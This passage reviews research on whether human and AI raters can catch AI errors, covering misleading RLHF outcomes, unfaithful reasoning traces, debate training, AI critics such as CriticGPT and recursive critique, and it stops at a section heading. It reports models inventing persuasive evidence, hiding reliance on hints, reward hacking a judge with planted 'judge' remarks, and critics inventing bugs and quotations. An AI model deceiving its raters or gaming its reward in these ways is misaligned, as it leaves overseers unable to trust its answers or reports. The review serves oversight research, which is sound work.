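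If people behave similarly, a rater might need only a few well-chosen sentences to judge a sub-answer. This would save people even more effort than it saves models, because people read much more slowly. But Kumar and colleagues selected sentences by how close they were to the claim, without trying to support either verdict. In Ought's experiment, experts chose quotations to win an argument, and short extracts misled raters about the full review. A few sentences may therefore be enough only if they are selected without favouring a verdict. Kumar and colleagues didn't test this, or whether their results hold for people.

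### A trace may not show the real reasoning

Researchers can test whether a trace reflects how the model reached its answer by putting a hint in the question and checking whether the trace mentions the hint when the model uses it. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a 2025 experiment found that reasoning models mentioned their reliance on a hint less than 20% of the time.

The trace can still affect the answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted text into the traces of three reasoning models, which processed it as if they had written it. Over 45,000 samples, the inserted hints reliably changed the models' answers. When the researchers asked the models to explain the changes, more than 90% of the explanations for the most extreme hints didn't acknowledge the inserted text. An explanation written afterwards can therefore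 leave out something that affected the answer.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes a faithful trace, which reflects the information the model relied on, from a valid one, which contains correct reasoning. A trace can be faithful but wrong. It can also be a valid argument for an answer the model reached in some other way.

A rater who can check every step of a mathematical proof and finds them all correct can accept the conclusion, however the model found it. But most of Palod and colleagues' participants couldn't check the steps. At best, they could treat careful-looking reasoning as a sign that the answer was right. That sign is less reliable if the model relied on something its reasoning never mentions, such as a misleading hint in the question.

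## Experiments on models trained to win raters' approval

If a model has been trained on raters' verdicts, careful-looking reasoning is a weaker sign that its answer is right, because RLHF discourages only the mistakes that raters notice.

### How training selects the errors that raters miss

Suppose a model gives 1,000 wrong answers, half with an obvious error and half with a subtle one. Raters catch 90% of the obvious errors but only 30% of the subtle ones. They reject 450 + 150 = 600 answers and accept the other 400, a false-positive rate of 40%.

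If training removes every wrong answer that the raters rejected, 50 obvious errors and 350 subtle ones remain. New raters who are as good as the first at spotting each kind of error would accept 5 + 245 = 250 of these 400 answers, or 62.5%, because seven out of eight errors are now subtle.

This is progress if the model learns to replace the removed answers with right ones, because it then makes fewer errors and raters accept fewer wrong answers in total. But a model that can't work out the right answers can only replace them with wrong answers that are more likely to pass. It still gives 1,000 wrong answers, now with seven subtle errors for every obvious one, and raters accept 625 of them.

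| | Share of errors that are subtle | False-positive rate | Wrong answers accepted, if the model learns right answers | Wrong answers accepted, if it only changes its errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 40% | 400 of 1,000 | 400 of 1,000 |
| After one round | 87.5% | 62.5% | 250 of 400 | 625 of 1,000 |
| After two rounds | 98% | 68.8% | 172 of 250 | 688 of 1,000 |

In the last column, approval rises in every round even though the model doesn't answer any more questions correctly. A developer who saw only the raters' verdicts would think the model was improving.

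The same selection can happen without retraining. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses a system that writes N answers to a question and returns the one with the highest reward. A larger N makes it more likely that the returned answer scored well because of a flaw in the reward. If 5% of a model's answers are wrong but unusually convincing, a set of twenty has a 64% chance of including at least one. In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested selection on ten programming questions. When they chose the best of up to 20 answers by an AI judge's approval, approval rose and accuracy fell.

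*When Your AIs Deceive You* proves that deception is one of two ways RLHF can fail when raters see only part of what happened.

### Wrong answers before and after training

Wen and colleagues tested whether this happens with real raters, using two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all its tests (34 on average).

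The researchers started with two small models, Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming, each with about 7 billion parameters. They first trained each model to imitate good answers, then trained it with RLHF, and compared its answers before and after RLHF.

For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on people's verdicts on arguments about this kind of question, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. For programming, they didn't have enough human ratings to train a reward model, so they used a substitute that rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests. In a pilot, raters had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own, 2.4 per program on average. The substitute agreed with raters' verdicts (a correlation of 0.59) almost as well as raters agreed with each other (0.63).

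For the final test, Wen and colleagues hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program in Python. They had already dismissed applicants who did badly in practice rounds, including some who simply agreed with the model. Raters had three minutes to judge an answer to a reading question, with the text in front of them, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own tests. They didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

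| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, reward from two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Raters approved more answers after RLHF, but the models were correct only slightly more often. The false-positive rate rose by 24.1 percentage points for reading and 18.3 for programming, which the paper's abstract writes as "24.1%" and "18.3%". Both are relative increases of about 60%.

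The researchers calculated false-positive rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. The rates therefore can't have risen because training fixed the easy questions and left the hard ones. The wrong answers themselves had become more convincing, as in the last column of the invented example.

Raters could say they weren't sure, which counted as rejecting the answer and so was an error whenever the answer was right. An error rate of 58.5% on a question with two options therefore doesn't necessarily mean that raters did worse than guessing. The false-positive rates don't have this problem, because unsure responses never add to them.

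Raters made more mistakes after RLHF, but not because they tried less hard. They used the full three minutes on reading questions both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on programs written after it (558 seconds compared with 540). The increase was also widespread, with between 71% and 90% of raters making more mistakes, depending on the task and reward.

Wen and colleagues read the wrong answers to see how RLHF had changed them. In the reading task, the model had invented evidence even before RLHF, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant. After RLHF, the invented evidence was more persuasive, and the model chose better quotations from the text to support wrong answers. It also contradicted itself less often, and the faults in its reasoning were harder to see.

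After RLHF, the programs were harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests, which faulty programs often passed. In one case, a program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests but passed every test the rater tried. The version from before RLHF passed 58.3%, but it was clearly organised and the rater could easily find its mistake. The programs written after RLHF also contained fewer of the careless slips that raters looked for first.

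As a control, the researchers trained models with a reward for correct answers. These models answered correctly more often, and the false-positive rate rose much less. The flawed reward therefore caused most of the effect.

They also tried a detection method that uses a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly recognised faulty code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than guessing on the RLHF-trained model. Like the planted errors in the reasoning experiments, deliberately created faults may be a poor substitute for those that arise unintentionally in training.

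### Whether the training was realistic

The experiment used small models that are now old, two kinds of task and short time limits. Wen and colleagues didn't test whether more time or more skilled raters would change the result. The most serious objection is to how they trained the reading model.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward model was given the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but not the text that the question was about. It could therefore reward arguments only for sounding right. The model in training received only the beginning of each text, cut off so early that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the examples didn't contain enough information to answer the question. Under these conditions, a model can't learn to be correct and can learn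 only to persuade.

When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training with the Chatbot Arena reward, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. The model had learned to give the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. They then switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, had it reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose.

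The missing text explains most of that gain, but not the whole difference between the two results. With the new model and the old cuts, accuracy hardly improved, but it didn't fall as the reward rose. The newer model or the added reasoning must therefore also have made some difference.

A second version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say they withheld the text from the reward model to imitate raters who don't have time to check a long document, as earlier debate experiments had done. They also argue that training software commonly cuts texts short. Chandna and colleagues answer that the original paper mentioned neither choice, and that judges in the earlier experiments had other aids.

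For their critique, Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the part with human raters. In the programming task, about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and programs had a length limit that might have encouraged dense code. But they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the programming result. They also accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

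The raters' verdicts still show that people can find a model's wrong answers much more convincing after training, but the critique undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF has as large an effect. The disputed set-up is informative about sub-answers. Its reward model lacked the text, like a rater who must judge a sub-answer without its source, and the model being trained saw only the start of the text, like a contributor who got too little context to answer. Training under both conditions produced persuasive wrong answers, and giving both models the full text removed most of the incentive to produce them.

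*Machine Bullshit* (2025) is consistent with these findings, though it did not measure raters' mistakes. It compared a model before and after RLHF. Afterwards, more than 80% of the model's answers received the highest satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%. The model also used more misleading language, including vague wording, unverified claims and true statements that give a false impression.

### Whether a justification helps raters find errors

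Wen and colleagues measured how often raters accept wrong answers, which depends partly on how hard the questions are. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) try to isolate what the justification contributes. They use the term "error verifiability" for how well a justification lets a rater tell whether the answer is right.

They first record whether a rater judges the answer correctly without seeing any justification. This sorts the answers into four cells, since the answer may be right or wrong and the rater's verdict may be right or wrong. They then find the share of correct verdicts in each cell when raters do see the justification, and average the four shares:

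v = ¼ (wrong answers accepted at first + wrong answers rejected at first + right answers rejected at first + right answers accepted at first)

Each term is the share of correct verdicts in that cell once raters have the justification. A rater who accepts every answer scores 0 in both wrong-answer cells and 1 in both right-answer cells, which gives 0.5 however accurate the model is. Guessing also gives 0.5, and perfect verdicts give 1.

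The next table shows the measure for Tulu 3.1, an openly available model, on school mathematics problems. The columns compare the model after it learned to imitate good answers with the same model after preference training, which adjusts it towards the preferred answer in each of many pairs. Three AI models acted as raters.

| Answer | Verdict without justification | Correct verdicts with justification, after imitation | After preference training |
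|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accepted | 0.717 | 0.602 |
| Wrong | Rejected | 0.872 | 0.824 |
| Right | Rejected | 0.872 | 0.889 |
| Right | Accepted | 0.955 | 0.977 |
| Average (v) | | 0.854 | 0.823 |

After preference training, the justifications exposed 60.2% of the errors that raters had missed at first, down from 71.7%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training makes all of a model's writing more fluent, which removes signs that an answer is wrong.

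The drop of more than 11 points is the largest in the results. The experiments covered two models and four sets of questions, and the average score fell only on school mathematics, rising on the other three sets for both models. The pattern is more consistent when the results are separated by whether the answer was right and whether raters accepted it at first. In all eight comparisons, raters caught fewer of the wrong answers they had rejected at first, and accepted more of the right answers they had rejected at first. In six of the eight, they also caught fewer of the wrong answers they had accepted at first. Preference training therefore made raters more willing to accept answers in general, which helped with right answers and hurt with wrong ones. The average usually rose because the gains were larger.

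Tulu's accuracy on school mathematics rose from 66% to 82%, so its wrong answers fell from about 68 to 36 out of 200 questions. Those that remained were probably on harder questions, which may be a simpler explanation for part of the loss. Wen and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing answers to the same questions, but Zhu and colleagues didn't.

More accurate models were also often harder to check. On a broad test of academic knowledge, DeepSeek-V3 answered 83% of questions correctly and scored 0.563 for verifiability, while the much smaller OLMo 2 answered 56% correctly and scored 0.654. Raters rejected some of DeepSeek-V3's wrong answers when they saw no justification. After reading a justification, they still rejected only 27.5% of those answers, compared with 84.4% for OLMo 2.

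The raters could reason before giving a verdict when they saw only the answer, but had to decide immediately when they also saw a justification. This difference may explain some of the drop, though it applied to both models.

The pattern also has exceptions. On competition mathematics, Llama 4 Maverick was 90% accurate and had the highest verifiability of the seven models tested. A model that was 98% accurate had the lowest verifiability, but its score depends on only about four wrong answers.

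### Nineteen students

To check whether AI raters resemble people, Zhu and colleagues recruited 19 university students who had passed a test of judging mathematical answers. Each student judged eight answers without a justification and eight others with one. They had about three minutes per answer and couldn't use tools or scratch paper.

The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the justification. The difference is about four verdicts out of 152, which could easily be chance. There is no sign that justifications helped these students, but the study is too small to show that they hurt accuracy.

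The AI raters were right only 55% of the time when they saw just the answer and could not reason about the problem. Showing them a justification raised this to 85%, but so did letting them reason about the problem themselves. The students may have gained nothing because they could already work through the problems. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, too, people who knew the answer did best when they had no reasoning to read.

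The AI raters agreed moderately with the students, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The students judged only competition mathematics and didn't compare answers from before and after preference training. The fall from 0.717 to 0.602 is therefore a finding about AI raters, and people might react differently.

### Why rewording isn't enough

Zhu and colleagues tried several ways to make errors easier to find without changing the answers. Rewriting a justification as numbered steps, in a more professional style or more concisely had mixed effects on competition mathematics but made school mathematics harder to check for every model. Having the model sound uncertain when it had low confidence barely helped, because its confidence poorly predicted whether it was right.

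Two methods worked better. For mathematics, a model compares the answer with other attempts at the same problem, then rewrites the justification to point out steps where the attempts disagree. This raised verifiability by 0.024 to 0.083 for all three models tested. For factual questions, a stronger model checks each claim in the justification, and notes beside the text mark the claims that are wrong or that it couldn't verify. This raised verifiability by 0.026 to 0.086.

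Both methods add information that the original justification lacks. If a model has learned the wrong date for a treaty, such as 1921, a clearer justification gives a rater who doesn't know the date no new way to check it. Comparing attempts works for mathematics because an error in one attempt often doesn't recur in the next, and a rater can check which version is right. Comparing attempts gave no consistent benefit on factual questions. A rater can't settle a disagreement about a date by reasoning, and if the model has learned the wrong date, every attempt may repeat it.

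The same limits would apply to sub-answers. Comparing attempts can't reveal an error that all of them share, and checking claims requires a more reliable source than the model being checked. For the most capable models, there may be no stronger model to use as that source.

### Adding an opponent during training

Developers can change the training so that a model wins approval only if its answer survives criticism, instead of repairing its justifications afterwards. Irving and colleagues intended debate to train models this way. Early attempts to train debaters didn't make judges significantly more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) then reported an improvement on reading questions, in debates where each debater had an assigned answer to defend.

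*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, Google DeepMind, August 2026) tested whether a debate opponent prevents reward hacking, which is earning reward by exploiting flaws in how it is measured. The researchers replaced human raters with an AI judge, a set-up known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was weaker than the model being trained and didn't change during the experiment.

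A model called Alice writes a solution to a mathematics problem, and a critic called Bob, the same model in another role, argues that the solution is wrong. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. If six votes favour Alice, she earns 0.75 and Bob earns 0.25. In the comparison case, the judge sees only Alice's solution. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure accuracy.

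Without Bob, the judge's approval kept rising, while accuracy rose and then fell. With Bob, accuracy reached a slightly higher peak and stayed there.

| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge sees Alice alone | 72.6% |
| Judge sees Alice and Bob | 74.7% |
| Reward for right answers, no judge | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the right answers. The gain is only two percentage points, and the researchers consider it more important that the accuracy lasted. Without an answer key, a developer couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

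Alice's tricks in the comparison case were often crude. Her solutions began to include remarks written as if by the judge or by Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained such remarks when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. A person would probably notice them, so how quickly Alice learned to fool this judge is weak evidence of how quickly a model would learn to fool people.

The researchers also tried having Alice write short numbered steps, so that the judge could check one small piece at a time. As Alice trained against the judge, accuracy peaked at a lower level than without the steps and then fell faster. The researchers suspect the format interfered with Alice's reasoning.

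### When the critic fools the judge

Bob also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials with no word limit, he wrote long criticisms and won almost every time, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. The researchers therefore limited him to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding the limit. They think a critic will fool the judge unless the rules restrain it, but a short limit may also prevent Bob from explaining a subtle error.

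Even with the limit, Bob found fault with correct solutions, although his instructions were to confirm them. He pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, but also quibbled about the wording of problems. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and shortening its replies, Bob invented quotations and errors. Letting Alice reply made up for much of the judge's weakness.

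In a post about the study, Brown-Cohen and Kenton say they tolerate a dishonest critic, Bob, because developers keep only Alice's first answer after training. Bob's honesty therefore doesn't matter as long as he pushes Alice to be correct. They compare him to a defence attorney who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty.

A smaller study, *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026), had more mixed results. The researchers also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics problems. The solver became more accurate, and with a weak judge it did better than a solver trained without a critic. But the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct answers. In longer debates, the critic first agreed with the solution and then attacked it in the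 last turn, when the solver could no longer respond. The published comparison used a single run of each method, and the researchers had put more effort into tuning debate than the alternative.

A critic that can identify the right answer may still struggle to convince a judge of it. Kenton and colleagues trained Bob separately, using the right answers. Bob learned to judge solutions correctly when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that a critic improved a weak judge's verdicts only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them.

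All the judges in these studies of critics were AI models, and most of the tasks had answers that software could check. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive errors to be harder to detect where there is no clear right answer, as with many sub-answers in open-ended research. They also scored a solution as correct whenever its final answer was right, so their accuracy figures don't show whether training with an opponent made the reasoning sounder.

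## Experiments in which raters get help from an AI critic

An AI critic can also help a human rater by reading the whole answer, along with any source material the rater has no time to read, and pointing out specific problems. The rater can then check each criticism instead of searching the whole answer for flaws.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which ChatGPT wrote a program that should open files only in a folder called "/safedir". The program checked whether a file's path began with those characters. The critic pointed out that files in a folder with a similar name would also pass. For example, "/safedir-old" begins with the same characters. A rater might never have noticed this flaw without the critic, but can confirm it in seconds.

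### Finding flaws in summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI researchers tested whether an AI critic could help raters judge summaries. They trained a model to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to criticise such summaries. A typical critique pointed out that the summary set a story in a medieval kingdom when it took place in a video game.

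Raters listed as many flaws as they could find in each summary. They had the full text, up to 3,840 tokens long, and no time limit. In half the trials they also saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. Each question had three summaries: one by the model, one by a person, and one in which the same person had deliberately hidden a flaw.

With the critiques, raters found about 50% more flaws. They criticised 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% without help, and gave them an average score of 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6. Most of the extra flaws were minor, but raters found more serious ones too.

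Raters may also have listed more flaws because they accepted false complaints from the AI critic. The deliberately misleading summaries can be used to check this, because their writers knew which flaws they had hidden and could judge whether the other complaints were valid.

| Misleading summaries | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Raters found the hidden flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Complaints that the writer judged valid | 73% | 71% |
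| Valid complaints per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

With help, raters made more complaints, but the share that were valid hardly changed, so the number of invalid complaints must also have risen, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. They still missed the hidden flaw more than half the time.

### Flaws the model detects but doesn't explain

A critic can only help with flaws it describes. To see how much a model's critiques leave out, Saunders and colleagues had the model write two answers to a question and compared two ways of choosing between them. In the first, the model chose the answer it rated less likely to be flawed. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each answer, people judged how serious the complaints were, and the answer with the less serious flaw was chosen. If the model's own choices are better, the model has detected problems that its critiques don't convey.

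This was true for summaries, and the gap didn't shrink with larger models, although they wrote more helpful critiques of their own work. The researchers suggest that a model might recognise a careless writer's style and suspect a flaw without knowing what it is, a suspicion that a rater can't check.

The gap reversed on addition problems and reading tests, where choosing by critique worked better. On these tasks a program judged the critiques, so the model could guess at flaws and wrong guesses did no harm.

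### Bugs in computer programs

McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a critic called CriticGPT with RLHF to find bugs in programs written by ChatGPT. Paid reviewers planted subtle bugs in the programs and described each one. The researchers asked the reviewers to check that an existing critic missed each bug at least a third of the time.

The researchers also used natural bugs, which earlier raters had caught. These were usually easier to find than the planted ones. In the experiments on reasoning traces, planted errors were probably easier to find than natural ones, but nobody had selected those planted errors to be hard.

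For comparison, other paid reviewers wrote critiques without AI help. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent about 50 minutes on each program, and could run the code and consult manuals. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than they did, and raters preferred its critiques to theirs more than 80% of the time. Ordinary ChatGPT also caught more bugs than the reviewers. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the reviewers making fewer comments, and then to gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs.

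For naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time. The comparison was with human critiques according to the abstract of OpenAI's paper, but with ChatGPT's critiques according to the company's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4*.

### Invented bugs

Both AI critics reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems much more often than people did, though CriticGPT did so less than ChatGPT. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one.

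Some reviewers started from CriticGPT's critique and edited it, often deleting comments but seldom adding any. The edited critiques were more complete than those by people working alone, but no more complete than CriticGPT's own. The reviewers helped mainly by removing complaints about invented or trivial problems, though some invented problems remained.

Every program in these tests had a known bug, so the study can't show how often a bug invented by the critic would lead a rater to reject a working program.

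CriticGPT also examined answers in ChatGPT's training data that a rater had called "flawless", most of which weren't code. When it reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem made the answer substantially worse. Second raters who worked without critiques marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers to a similar degree.

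This comparison probably exaggerates how much the critiques helped people find flaws. The 24% comes only from answers that CriticGPT had objected to, which were more likely to be flawed. There was also no answer key, so some reviewers may have accepted false complaints.

### The cost of a false alarm

OpenAI later built a code reviewer for everyday use. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they let it miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because engineers stop using a tool that wastes their time. They want complaints for which this value is high:

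P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose catching a real bug saves 60 minutes and a false alarm wastes 5 minutes, not counting the time spent checking the complaint. If checking takes 10 minutes, a complaint is worth raising when it is at least 23% likely to be right. If checking takes 40 minutes, that threshold rises to 69%.

The reviewer caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could run code and read the whole project, not only the changed lines. A critic of sub-answers may have the same difficulty as the rater if it sees only a fragment, and could object to something that another part of the work explains.

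Engineers change their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This suggests they find many comments useful, but they may also act on mistaken comments or ignore correct ones. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could come to treat a review with no complaints as a guarantee of safety.

### Showing evidence without a verdict

An AI assistant can give a rater evidence, reasoning, a verdict or all three. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared these options for fact-checking sentences written by Google's Gemini. The assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and judged whether the sentence was accurate. It could mislead raters by approving a false sentence or objecting to a true one.

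The main comparison covered 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence. Its verdicts on these were right only about 60% of the time. Ten separate groups, averaging about 72 people each, saw different parts of its output or none of it.

Search results and quotations worked best. When the assistant's hidden verdict was right, they raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, raters scored 64.0% with them and 61.5% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the verdict was right, but when it was wrong, raters did significantly worse than those with no help.

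In a later round, raters from the same pool had become more practised, and quotations no longer made a significant difference. Seeing the assistant's full output, including its confidence, now made raters less accurate overall.

In the earlier round, quotations were still useful when the assistant and the raters divided the work. When the assistant judged the sentences it was confident about and a majority vote of raters with quotations settled the rest, overall accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the assistant alone.

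Recchia and colleagues tested a weaker form of help, in which GPT-4 suggested what to look up but provided no evidence. Their 106 participants judged GPT-4's answers to 48 questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Half of the participants also saw GPT-4's list of research questions. For a translation into Lojban, one suggestion was to look up the exact meaning of "klaku", the word GPT-4 had translated as "cry".

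People with the list were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. Accepting every answer would have been right 75% of the time. People with the list did significantly worse in the first of two waves, but not in the second, which had different instructions and payments. Experts thought that each list for a wrong answer contained at least one helpful question, but often fewer than half of the questions were helpful. Participants still had to work out which questions mattered and find the evidence themselves.

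### Critiques of critiques

If a critique is easier to judge than an answer, a critique of that critique might be easier still. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* with 32 university graduates and 64 multiple-choice questions per task.

Two people first answered a question and explained their reasoning. Others compared the two answers, wrote critiques and gave their own answers. At the next level, a person compared two of these critiques and also gave an answer. People at every level could see the question and all the earlier work.

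A critique of critiques uses the work of five people. For comparison, the last column shows the better result from either a vote among direct answers or a vote among critiques, each of which takes about as much work.

| Task | Direct answer | Critique | Critique of critiques | Best vote for similar effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 86.6% |
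| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 78.1% |
| Civil service test | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 84.9% |

Accuracy rose at each level, but most of the gain came from having more people work on the question. Critiques of critiques beat voting by at most four percentage points, or two to three questions out of 64. The researchers added a third level of critique for two tasks, and accuracy reached 67.2% in English and 93.8% in mathematics, compared with 63.3% and 91.2% for the best voting results.

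The researchers then replaced the earlier work with answers and critiques from two versions of the model Qwen2.5. They used harder questions on which the models did better than the participants.

| Task and model size | No AI help | AI answers | Adding AI critiques | Adding critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7 billion parameters | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, 72 billion | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
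| English, 7 billion | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, 72 billion | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

Most of the improvement came from seeing the AI answers. Adding critiques raised accuracy in three of the four cases, and adding critiques of critiques lowered it in the same three. In the fourth case, critiques lowered accuracy and critiques of critiques raised it. Each fall was between one and three questions out of 64, so the experiment can't reliably show where adding another level stops helping.

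Participants also saved little time, spending about 15 to 25 minutes on a question even with AI help. They could see the question and everything written about it, so they could solve it from scratch. The experiment therefore doesn't test a rater who sees only the final critique.

The researchers also left out questions that the model always got wrong, where every answer and critique might repeat the same mistake. A separate test without people suggests this would be a serious problem. When a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 criticised two wrong answers, it reached the right answer only 1.1% of the time. With another level of critique, it did so 1.6% of the time.

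### When a complaint is easier to judge

Saunders and colleagues pointed out that all these methods assume the help is easier to judge than the original answer. Their own raters showed no sign of this when comparing critiques. They agreed about 75% of the time on which critique was more helpful, and about as often on which answer was better.

McAleese and colleagues found that raters comparing critiques of a program agreed more often when they had a description of a known bug. Critics trained only on comparisons without planted bugs did much worse. Raters may therefore struggle to judge critiques unless they already know what is wrong with the program, and in practice they wouldn't know.

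Raters can judge an AI critic's complaints more easily when the complaints point to something they can look up. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024), an AI system marked possible errors in translations before people reviewed them. The time per marked error fell from 71 to 31 seconds, with no loss of quality and little sign that people simply followed the AI's marks.

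A reported number can be just as easy to check. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI-written criticisms of papers from the Nature family of journals. One scientist confirmed a criticism that a paper had numbers in the wrong order and so reported a physiologically impossible value.

A complaint that something is missing is harder to confirm. Researchers built the test in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) by planting errors in psychology papers. AI models found the first errors too easily, so the researchers made harder ones by deleting text, such as the sentence explaining how the main measure was calculated. A rater who sees only one passage can't tell whether a complaint about such a gap is right, because the explanation may be elsewhere in the paper.

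Other complaints depend on outside facts. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), students explained why they accepted or rejected flawed AI suggestions for their research proposals. Students who rejected suggestions with a faulty inference mostly identified the fault, which they could see in the text. Those who rejected suggestions with a fabricated claim most often objected that the suggested theory didn't fit their hypothesis, and paid less attention to whether the claim was true.

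A quotation doesn't always solve this problem, because a critic could quote accurately but out of context, as some experts did in Ought's film-review experiment. A rater who confirmed the quotation would still be misled.

For some questions, checking a critic's complaint only raises another hard question. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a plan to solve climate change. Judging the plan may require answering complex economic questions, and those answers may depend on predictions about the effects of climate change.

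A rater who can't check a complaint has to rely on how often the critic is right. Suppose 950 of 1,000 sub-answers are right, and a critic objects to 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. A rater who accepts every complaint catches 40 wrong answers but also rejects 95 right ones. If the rater can check the complaints and correctly judges 90% of the justified ones and 90% of the unjustified ones, they catch 36 wrong answers and reject only about 10 right ones.

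A critic may also discourage the rater from checking answers. In two of the five model pairings in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the AI judges checked answers much less often once a critic had commented. In the other three, a single critique gave the judge most of the benefit of a longer debate.

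## Experiments in which AI systems argue before a human judge

Unlike a critic, who only attacks an answer, a debater also defends one. The first experiments with human judges used hard reading questions, and their results seem to conflict because short debates didn't help the judges but later, longer ones did. The judges' access to the text also differed between experiments, which explains much of the disagreement.

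### Arguments that added nothing

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether adding a round of counter-arguments would help judges answer multiple-choice questions about long texts. The questions came from QuALITY, and judges saw two of the possible answers to each, one right and one wrong. People wrote all the arguments. In an early trial, reading one argument for each answer hadn't made judges more accurate.

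One question was about the main concern of an alien ship carrying off a group of people. The right answer was to deliver them unharmed to its master. The argument for the wrong answer was that the ship's masters must be bounty hunters, because bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed. The counter-argument was that the story never mentions bounty hunters.

The judges had up to five minutes for each judgement and could look at the story. Without it, they would have had to take this reply on trust. The researchers hired 32 judges and kept the 16 who did best in a pilot. Judges always saw quotations the writers had selected, but only sometimes saw the arguments.

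After the counter-arguments, judges were right 72.2% of the time with arguments and 74.8% without, a difference that wasn't significant. Judges could also abstain, and when the researchers changed the scoring to favour abstaining unless a judge was at least 75% sure, the figures were 64.7% with arguments and 66.7% without. The early trial had shown that quotations raise accuracy, so judges apparently got what they needed from the quotations and the story.

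### Quotations from a hidden text

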